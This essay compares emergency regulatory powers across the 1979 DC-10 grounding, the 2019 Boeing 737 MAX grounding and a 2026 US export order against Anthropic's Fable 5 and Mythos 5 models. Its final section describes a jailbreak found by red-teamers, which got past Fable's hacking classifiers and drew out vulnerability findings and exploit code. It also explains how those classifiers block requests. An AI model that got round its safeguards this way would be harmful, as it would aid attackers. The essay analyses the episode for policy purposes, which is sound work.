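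The holder now has two days after receiving the order to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency. The NTSB cannot extend this statutory deadline, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency*. The NTSB must rule within five days of the request. If it finds no emergency, the order is suspended while the appeal continues. Otherwise the order stays in effect, and the NTSB must decide the whole appeal within 60 days. A holder who skips the emergency petition has ten days to appeal but must surrender the certificate in the meantime, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*.

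This procedure is much more favorable to the target than the NRC's. The reviewer is a separate agency, and both rulings have firm deadlines. A certificate holder also has to win only once to get the order put on hold. An NTSB administrative law judge decides whether there is an emergency, and nobody can appeal that ruling to the board's members, a practice that the NTSB made indefinite in *Practice and procedures* (2003). An NRC licensee that wins before the agency's judges must still wait for the Commission while its plant stays shut.

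Under these rules McDonnell Douglas would have had until 8 June 1979 to file a petition, and would have received a ruling by 13 June. Its hearing actually began on 2 July. But the quicker ruling might not have helped, because it would have addressed only whether the danger was too urgent to wait. Less than three weeks after 273 deaths, with cracks turning up in aircraft that inspectors had passed, few judges would have denied the urgency. The 60-day limit would not have helped either, because the grounding ended before 60 days had passed.

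The FAA can also issue emergency orders "with or without notice" under section 46105(c), as it did to ground the 737 MAX.

### The ban on foreign DC-10s

A US suspension does not directly cancel certificates that other countries have issued. Later on 6 June the FAA therefore issued *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40*, which prohibited any DC-10 from operating in US airspace. The order caused little conflict at first. The British regulator suspended its own DC-10 certificates after the FAA acted, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1979), and other regulators did the same.

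The Europeans then moved faster than the FAA. On 18 June representatives of 14 countries and 13 airlines met in Zurich, with FAA observers, and approved a programme of inspections and maintenance. Britain restored its certificates the next day, and other European countries followed. On 25 June the Europeans asked the United States to let these DC-10s in. It refused, and British Caledonian, Lufthansa, Swissair and the Swiss charter airline Balair went to court.

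The airlines relied on the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international civil aviation. Under Article 33, each country must recognise an airworthiness certificate from the country where an aircraft is registered, if the certificate was issued under requirements that meet the treaty's minimum standards. A US statute also required the FAA to act consistently with treaties.

The FAA never alleged that any of these countries had fallen below the minimum standards. Its lawyer conceded this at the hearing and said the agency was keeping the argument in reserve. The appeals court decided the case on that omission. Robb wrote that substandard certification was the only ground on which one country could question another's judgement that an aircraft was airworthy. He said a government that wanted to rely on that ground "must grasp that nettle", even though the accusation was diplomatically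 sensitive.

The government had two better arguments. The first relied on Article 9, which lets a country temporarily prohibit flying over its territory in an emergency. The court read this as a power to close airspace to all aircraft because of conditions on the ground, such as a military operation, and not to exclude one model because of doubts about its design. The second was that the foreign certificates rested on the American type certificate, so they lost their basis when Bond suspended it. The court did not decide whether this argument could ever succeed. It found no evidence that these countries had relied on the American certificate, and the British had asked for extra proof on matters such as metal fatigue.

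The court set the ban aside in 1981, about two years after the FAA had lifted it. The government argued that the case was moot. The judges disagreed, because a five-week ban will nearly always end before a court can rule on it, and the FAA still claimed the power to impose another. The airlines hoped to seek damages, but the court expressed no opinion on that. They had lost five weeks of American traffic and gained a precedent for future bans. In 2019 the FAA again barred foreign-registered aircraft, this time the 737 MAX.

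The ruling constrains a national regulator only if its government has promised to recognise foreign approvals. In that case, serious doubts about a product approved abroad are not enough to ban it. The regulator has to challenge the foreign authority's standards, persuade that authority to act, or perhaps show that the foreign approval depended on the regulator's own approval. Persuasion worked for about two weeks in 1979, until the Europeans were satisfied but the Americans were not. Countries that agree to recognise each other's AI licences would be wise to include an emergency exception that lets either regulator suspend recognition of a single model's licence long enough for the two to compare evidence.

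## The Boeing 737 MAX grounding of 2019

On 13 March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with an emergency order of prohibition, which bans an operation with immediate effect. Two of the planes had crashed in less than five months, killing 346 people. China, the European Union and Canada had already grounded the model. The FAA kept its order in force for 20 months. People still disagree about whether it should have acted a few days earlier, or after the first crash.

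### MCAS and the November 2018 directive

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Within about a week, investigators had linked the crash to a faulty sensor and software that few pilots had heard of.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with its nose high. MCAS corrected for this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing wanted the aircraft to feel like older 737s so airlines could avoid expensive retraining. But MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch,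 but MCAS started again five seconds after they released it. Each time, it moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its position, so the movements could add up until the pilots could not hold the nose up, according to the FAA (2020). On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

The pilots could have stopped MCAS for good with two cut-out switches. But most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had asked in 2016 to leave it out of the flight manual and the FAA had agreed. This history comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

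On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It required airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals on what to do if the stabiliser moved without a command. Pilots were to follow the existing procedure, which includes using the cut-out switches. The directive listed nine possible signs of the fault, including a warning that the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, that warning worked on fewer than a fifth of MAX aircraft.

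The directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft, and Stephen Dickson, who later became the agency's administrator, explained that an unfamiliar term could have confused pilots in an emergency. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary stabiliser fault, so pilots needed to understand the system to diagnose it. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, after many of them had asked for more information.

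The FAA regarded the directive as a stopgap. It had already decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS.

### The estimate of fifteen crashes

On 3 December 2018 FAA engineers completed an estimate of what would happen if Boeing never fixed the software. They predicted 15.4 more fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The public learned of the estimate a year later, when the House committee released the worksheet.

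The engineers used the FAA's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. For faults that occur at random, the method multiplies the expected number of faults by the chance that a fault causes a fatal accident, as the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains. In simplified form, with an aircraft-year meaning one aircraft in service for one year:

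- expected crashes = aircraft-years × faults per aircraft-year × chance that a fault causes a crash
- expected deaths = expected crashes × people on board × deaths per person on board

The table lists the published figures, followed by three that we can work out from them if every aircraft serves for 30 years.

| | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4,800 | FAA input |
| Years of service | 30 | FAA input |
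| Faults that pilots fail to handle | 1 in 100 | FAA assumption |
| Deaths per person on board | 1.05 | FAA input |
| Fatal crashes | 15.4 | FAA result |
| Deaths | 2,921 | FAA result |
| False MCAS activations | 1,540 | 15.4 ÷ 0.01 |
| Aircraft-years per false activation | About 94 | 4,800 × 30 ÷ 1,540 |
| People on board | About 181 | 2,921 ÷ 15.4 ÷ 1.05 |

The ratio of 1.05 means that everyone on board dies, along with five people on the ground for every hundred in the aircraft.

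The result depends heavily on how often pilots are assumed to mishandle the fault. If they mishandle it one time in ten instead of one in a hundred, the same calculation gives 154 crashes. The FAA had little data on this rate. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told the newspaper that for a similar assessment of a different fault, he asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would respond wrongly, got hugely varying answers, and settled on one in a hundred.

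Boeing already had evidence that the figure for the MAX was too optimistic. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

But the FAA could also have checked the assumption against the Lion Air crash. Airlines had about 240 MAX aircraft by then and had flown the model for 17 months, which comes to at most 340 aircraft-years. At one false activation per 94 aircraft-years, the FAA should have expected no more than about four false activations, and one had already destroyed an aircraft. One crash is a tiny sample, but the assumption of 1 in 100 could hold only if the November directive had made pilots far better at handling the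 fault, and the directive did not even name the system.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

The FAA used the prediction of 15 crashes to decide how quickly Boeing had to fix the software, rather than as a reason to ground the aircraft, as Dickson explained when the estimate became public. The prediction was for 30 years without a fix, but the FAA expected one by July 2019. The fleet was also less than a tenth of its eventual size.

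The short-term risk looked much smaller. If the fleet averaged 400 aircraft from the start of December to the end of July, the chance of another crash in those eight months was about 1 in 35 on the FAA's assumptions. That is high for an airliner, but it is easier to see how officials could tolerate it. If pilots mishandled one fault in ten, however, the chance was about 1 in 4. The decision to keep flying therefore depended on the assumed share of faults that pilots would mishandle, which an engineer might have estimated by averaging a few colleagues' guesses.

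The FAA's guidelines required the agency to issue at least a directive if the estimated fleet risk exceeded 0.02, and it had already done so. In written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives, the agency said that it would never accept a risk of more accidents without acting immediately, and cited the directive and the redesign. Its review board discussed the estimate at three meetings between November and February, with a Boeing safety engineer observing. On 13 February, an FAA manager and Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX signed a schedule for the fix.

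It is not clear how far up the agency the estimate went. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the House committee that he was not familiar with the details. On 14 February he briefed two senior members of the committee and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly another 150 aircraft between the two crashes.

The FAA also wrongly expected a quick fix. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the new software might take about six weeks. Boeing sent the FAA its proposed plan on 21 January, and the software was still not ready in March.

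### From 10 to 13 March

On Sunday 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA had partial data from ground stations, which pick up the position, speed and altitude that aircraft broadcast.

China's aviation regulator grounded the MAX on Monday 11 March. The same day, the FAA told other regulators that people were comparing the crash to Lion Air's but that it had no data to draw conclusions from. It received more detailed tracking data from satellites that day and began to analyse it.

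On Tuesday 12 March more countries grounded the aircraft, including Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Singapore. EASA suspended MAX flights throughout the European Union. At 6:10 that evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, said that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no other regulator had given the FAA data that would justify action.

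The Transportation Department's Inspector General later found that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had already recommended a grounding because the accidents looked similar, according to MarketBeat's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allowed. An official said the analysis suggested a 25 per cent chance of an accident within 60 days. Under the December assumptions, the chance over 60 days for the world fleet would have been less than 1 per cent.

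The headline somewhat overstates this evidence. According to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, the FAA waited for more detailed data and did not override an internal recommendation. Both accounts could be right if the engineers gave their opinions but the office never made a formal recommendation. The FAA has also said that it completed a risk analysis on 12 March that supported the grounding, as FlightGlobal (2019) reported. If so, it did so on the same day Elwell announced that there was no basis to act.

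FAA staff worked on the satellite data into the early hours of Wednesday 13 March. That morning, Boeing asked for an urgent call with Bahrami. Boeing staff overlaid the flight paths of the two aircraft and explained the similarities. They also had a piece of wreckage from Ethiopia, part of the mechanism that moves the wing flaps, and it was in the retracted position. Flaps extend from the back of the wing for take-off and landing, and MCAS works only when they are retracted, so the software could have been active. Bahrami recalled going straight to Elwell's office and telling him they needed to ground the fleet.

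Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, said the satellite data showed a flight path similar to Lion Air's but acknowledged that this was not conclusive. Boeing announced that it had recommended suspending the whole world fleet. President Trump told reporters about the US grounding shortly before the FAA made it public at 3 p.m. His announcement had no legal effect by itself, and the aircraft had to stop flying because Elwell signed an order.

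### What the order required

The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) contains the full text of the short order. Elwell relied mainly on section 46105(c) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. This section lets the FAA issue orders that take effect at once if its head determines that an emergency related to safety in air commerce requires immediate action. The agency must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency and give it priority when practicable.

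Elwell made three findings. The first two described the crashes, and the third was that the two MAX models covered, the 737-8 and the 737-9, had nearly identical designs. He said there was an emergency because the wreckage and the refined satellite data indicated "some similarities" between the accidents, which warranted investigating the "possibility of a shared cause".

Elwell did not find that the MAX was unsafe or that the accidents had the same cause, and the order doesn't mention MCAS. An airworthiness directive would have required the FAA to determine that the design had an unsafe condition, but Section 46105(c) let the agency act while it was still investigating.

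The order also covered aircraft that a directive would not have. It prohibited US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere, and anyone, including foreign airlines, from flying one in US territory. But a court had ruled a similar ban on foreign DC-10s unlawful in 1981. The 2019 ban caused less friction, presumably because so many other countries had already grounded the aircraft.

An aircraft already in the air could continue to its next planned landing but could not take off again. Forcing every MAX to divert would have created new risks, and the defect had been present on every earlier flight. The FAA could still permit special flights without passengers and issue experimental certificates for Boeing to test its changes.

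Individuals and small businesses faced fines of up to $13,333 per flight. Pilots faced fines of up to $1,466 or the loss of their licences. For a large airline, the greater threat was that the FAA could revoke its operating certificate.

The condition for lifting the order was vague. The order would last until the FAA determined that the prohibitions were no longer needed to address an emergency. Unlike the NRC with the Surry reactors in 1979, the FAA could not specify a remedy, because it had not yet established what was wrong.

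### How an airline could have challenged it

Section 46105(c) does not give an airline a hearing within the FAA. An airline could not have used the NTSB's five-day emergency review either, because that review covers action against certificates and the grounding order left every certificate in place.

As with an airworthiness directive, the remaining way to challenge the order was to petition a federal appeals court, which anyone with a substantial interest in it could do within 60 days. Under section 46110, the court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Elwell's findings would have been hard to attack because it was undisputed that two aircraft of the same design had crashed. A challenger would have had to argue that the similarities between the crashes did not amount to an emergency.

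Boeing would have had difficulty making this argument because it had recommended the grounding. An airline could have tried, but it would have been asking a court to let it carry passengers on an aircraft that most of the world had grounded.

The bigger weakness in the procedure appears in long groundings, because the statute requires the FAA to begin a proceeding immediately but sets no deadline for finishing it. The FAA did not publish its proposed rule until 6 August 2020, almost 17 months after the order. No scheduled review required the agency to justify the order again to someone who accepted the emergency in March 2019 but thought it had ended by the following spring.

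### Twenty months to release

The order directly affected only part of the fleet. On 11 March 2019, 59 operators worldwide had 387 MAX aircraft, 74 of them on the US register, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). Foreign regulators and airlines grounded most of the other 313.

Boeing at first changed only the conditions under which MCAS would activate and reset. As the FAA tested these changes, it began to examine the whole system that moves the stabiliser. A joint review with Boeing found another possible failure in the flight control computers. It was extremely unlikely, but pilots would have needed to respond quickly to save the aircraft. Boeing added a monitor that compares the computers' commands and stops erroneous ones.

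The final design fixed the faults in MCAS. The software now uses both angle sensors and does not activate if either is faulty. It activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and it never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot control the aircraft with the elevator, the movable panel at the back of the stabiliser. Boeing also separated some wiring, made the sensor-disagreement warning work on every aircraft, and revised or added eight emergency procedures. More than 40 FAA staff worked full time on the review, which took more than 60,000 hours of work.

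The FAA approved the amended design on 17 November 2020, and Dickson rescinded the order the next day. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) describes a release in three parts:

- New aircraft built to the amended design could fly once they had their certificates.
- Foreign-registered aircraft could return to US airspace immediately, as far as the order was concerned.
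- Aircraft already on the US register stayed under the order until the FAA published Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02, which required owners to modify each aircraft before it flew again.

The FAA replaced an order that stopped the whole fleet with a directive that kept each US aircraft on the ground until its owner had modified it, so airlines could not fly unmodified aircraft in between. Airlines also had to complete new pilot training and maintenance before resuming service.

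For foreign aircraft, the FAA would now rely on Article 33 of the Chicago Convention and restrict access to US airspace if the foreign regulator did not require the new design or something at least as safe. This fits the 1981 ruling much better than a ban on the model, because it concerns the foreign regulator's standards.

Canada and Europe conducted their own reviews and did not lift their groundings until January 2021. Leeham News' *Pontifications* reported that both had announced they would require more than the FAA. Early on, Canada had indicated that it would probably require simulator training, and EASA had wanted a third source of data on the aircraft's angle.

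The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, or over $32 million a day, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. Boeing would have lost much of this even without the FAA's order, because other regulators had grounded most of the fleet and airlines were unlikely to want to fly the aircraft without a fix.

### Was the FAA right to wait for data?

Elwell (2019), in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, defended the FAA to Congress as a "data-driven" agency. He said it had examined the safety records of US airlines that flew the MAX and found no systemic problems, and that foreign regulators had offered no data. The FAA grounded the MAX the same day that evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracks linked the two crashes.

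Waiting for data before grounding an aircraft has some merit. Two crashes of the same model can have unrelated causes, and a regulator that grounds aircraft under public pressure may stop a safe fleet and then struggle to decide when to let it fly again. CNN (2023) reported that the Inspector General concluded that waiting for detailed data was consistent with the FAA's usual processes.

The House committee thought the FAA had been gambling with the public's safety since the Lion Air crash by continuing to rely on pilots to compensate for a dangerous defect it knew about. The FAA was waiting for evidence that the aircraft was unsafe, when it should have asked whether there was still good reason to believe it was safe.

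The committee has the better argument, largely because the second crash was itself evidence about the risk. For a rough calculation, suppose a modern airliner has a fatal crash unrelated to MCAS once in five million flights. In the 132 days between the accidents, the MAX fleet averaged about 310 aircraft. At four flights a day each, they made about 164,000 flights, so the chance of an unrelated crash was about 3 per cent. On the FAA's December assumptions, the chance of an MCAS crash in the same period was about 1 per cent. So before anyone examined the wreckage, there was about a 1 in 4 chance that MCAS was responsible. If pilots instead mishandled one fault in ten, the chance was nearly 4 in 5.

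These numbers are crude, and they leave out witness accounts and ground-station data. But even 1 in 4 is a lot when the suspected defect has just killed 189 people and nobody has fixed it. The US airlines' records were weak evidence on the other side, because with 74 aircraft and one false activation per 94 aircraft-years, it would not have been surprising if no US crew had ever encountered the fault.

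Elwell's point that other regulators had no data is also less persuasive than it sounds, because they didn't need special data to see that a nearly new model had crashed twice soon after take-off. Canada is the most useful comparison because it looked at data before acting. Garneau had satellite tracks similar to the FAA's and considered them inconclusive but sufficient, while the FAA also cited the wreckage. Canada acted only a few hours before the FAA, so we shouldn't read too much into the difference.

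Section 46105(c) did not require the FAA to wait. Congress did not specify what kind of evidence an emergency requires, and the order Elwell eventually signed cited only a possible shared cause. In practice, the FAA wanted more evidence than the law required, like the NRC staff who wanted proof of a leak at Davis-Besse. The Inspector General called the FAA's processes outdated and noted that the agency had not updated its main guidance for more than a decade.

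The three days probably mattered less than the four months before them. Based on the engineer's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of a crash in 60 days, letting the 74 US aircraft fly for three more days carried a risk of roughly 1 in 360. Waiting had too little benefit to justify that risk, but no US aircraft crashed. Keeping the MAX flying after the Lion Air crash was a much worse decision, because the FAA knew about the defect, had decided that the aircraft needed a redesign, and could have grounded it until Boeing delivered one.

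The FAA would have found it harder to ground the MAX in December 2018, however. Doing so would have been expensive and would have followed a single accident abroad, and officials believed a fix was only months away. They might also have struggled to explain why they had not acted in November. The agency has since acted more quickly after single accidents, with the 737-9 in 2024 and the MD-11 in 2025.

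### Delegated certification and the 2020 reform law

The FAA was also judging a design it had approved only two years earlier, and it had relied on Boeing for much of the approval work. It authorises some manufacturers to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. In 2019 there were 79 authorised organisations. Elwell said this was not self-certification, because the FAA supervises the work and decides which parts to handle itself. Delegation also has advantages, since a manufacturer has far more engineers who understand its aircraft than the FAA does.

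The arrangement left the FAA poorly informed about MCAS. In 2016, Boeing gave the software more power to move the stabiliser but did not repeat several of its earlier tests. An international panel found that separate groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so few people could see what the system might do. The FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. A draft of that review concluded that Boeing had broken no rules.

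This affected the FAA's ability to stop the aircraft as well as its decision to approve it. FAA staff were estimating the risk from a system they had only just begun to study, with help from the company that would lose most from a grounding. Boeing also provided crucial evidence on 13 March, and the FAA might have acted even later if Boeing had been slower to call.

The FAA kept all MCAS-related approvals for the return to service to itself. Congress then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act limits delegation, strengthens oversight of the company employees who do the FAA's work, and addresses cockpit warnings and appeals of certification decisions, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2023). It also required an expert panel on delegation. The FAA accepted the panel's 53 recommendations in full, according to the FAA's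 *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Forty-four of the recommendations were addressed to Boeing.

The act also commissioned the National Academies' review of the risk method. The reviewers recommended that the FAA account for uncertainty in its inputs, gather data on how crews actually respond to faults, and have outsiders check its most important assessments. They suggested the NRC's approach to risk analysis as a model. They found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method, and the FAA refused to discuss the December 2018 estimate with them.

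## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The department lifted the last of the restrictions 18 days later. The FAA took just as long to let the 737-9 fly again in 2024, but it was using a power Congress had given it to deal with unsafe aircraft. No one had a similar power over unsafe AI models, so the department used export law.

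### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown in ten days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and let only selected organisations use it. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

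Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the later action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of this sentence. The action certainly contradicts its spirit, but section 3(c) only stops officials from citing that section as a legal basis for licensing. It doesn't forbid them to use other laws, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have.

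Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block what look like requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error.

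A jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards, usually a cleverly worded request. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found one for Fable 5. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House.

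The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

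Anthropic complied in under five hours, while the operators at Peach Bottom had 36 hours to cool one reactor. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it quickly, but that may not end the danger.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Normally an exporter can look up in published rules whether a product needs a licence. BIS can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction from then on. BIS gives no public notice and holds no comment period beforehand.

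According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly sent these letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop sales to specific customers in China. Public restrictions often follow. A company that receives such a letter loses some customers but can go on selling the product to everyone else.

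Lutnick's letter was far broader. Its main sentence, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or any "foreign person". The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, even if they live in the United States or work for Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The government never announced the letter, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

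Unlike a reactor, Fable had no licence to withdraw, so Lutnick created a licence requirement that Anthropic did not yet meet. In theory the company could have kept serving Americans while it applied for a licence, but it had never needed to check its users' nationality and could not build a way to do so in an evening.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the order's legal basis plausible on its face but noted that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is not obvious what Anthropic would be exporting. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they never leave the company's servers, since a user abroad only sends a question and receives an answer.

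Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to Fable counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology is an export only if someone "releases" the technology to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote access.

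The government has two decent replies. First, the rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, and a model's answers might contain some. Second, foreign companies can train their own models on many of its answers, a technique called distillation, to copy part of its ability without seeing its weights. The first argument would justify controlling dangerous answers, but most people were not asking Fable for cyberweapons. The second would justify controlling access to almost any advanced model, and the essay points out that the rules exempt a comparable case. Skilled engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, yet giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

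Lutnick also cited 15 CFR 744.22, an oddly narrow regulation on military-intelligence uses and users linked to a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter covered users from Britain and Canada too, and Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use. The other provision he cited, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows interim controls on emerging technology.

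Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process attached to section 4817, what technical evaluations it had relied on, and what would persuade it to lift the restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered the first of these at a House hearing in July, saying there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

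Stopping a model is easier than releasing it, because the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but none of them has to sign an is-informed letter.

### What a court could have reviewed

Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts most of what the department does under the Export Control Reform Act from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, which would normally give a company some protection. The exemption covers notice and comment, the duty in section 558(c) to warn a licensee, and the chapter that lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. Companies still have a right to a hearing before the department fines them, but that would have helped Anthropic only if it had disobeyed the order.

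A company can still argue in court that the government violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its legal powers. The second claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in Xinjiang challenged its place on a US trade blacklist. A federal appeals court held that the company had to show that the government had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and thought the company was unlikely to succeed. In Anthropic's case, a judge could probably have considered whether using a model is an export, but not whether the evidence of a jailbreak was sound.

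The constitutional claim might have been more interesting. When the Supreme Court has let the government delay a hearing, it has assumed that there would be one "at some stage", and Lutnick's letter offered none. But courts give the government a lot of leeway over foreign trade. The export regulations let companies ask the head of BIS to reconsider an administrative action, with no fixed deadline for an answer. It is unclear whether this procedure applies to a letter from the Commerce Secretary, who is that official's boss.

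No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose platform was built on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped the suit after it regained access to the model, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Legion could have continued, as the European airlines did after the 1979 DC-10 ban ended, but a small company has little reason to pay for a lawsuit when all it could still win is a precedent.

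### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, set out the administration's case the day after the order. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak, that it could make a cyberweapon usable, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government acted reluctantly. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Another called export controls a last resort after hours of "begging", in remarks to Politico quoted by IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Kessler later denied that the order was based on a phone call and said that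 the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code that exploited one of them.

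Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. But its claims are specific, and Amazon and the government have the original report and could easily contradict them. If the claims are right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

That doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Fable is the same model as Mythos with more safeguards, so even a gap that has exposed little so far might lead to something worse. Anthropic says this gap only let through harmless requests of the kind it blocks as a precaution. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and had not found one.

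The government has published nothing showing that Anthropic is wrong. Kessler said the department's technical assessments come from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards Fable had before the order and the ones it had after, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought well of the earlier safeguards, which the department had considered too weak to leave in use.

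It is also hard to see why the order covered Mythos 5. Its few approved users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so the discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards gave the government no new information about Mythos. And if the flaw was serious, the government should have looked at the other models that shared it, as the FAA looked beyond the MD-11 when it extended its directive to another aircraft, the DC-10. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies.

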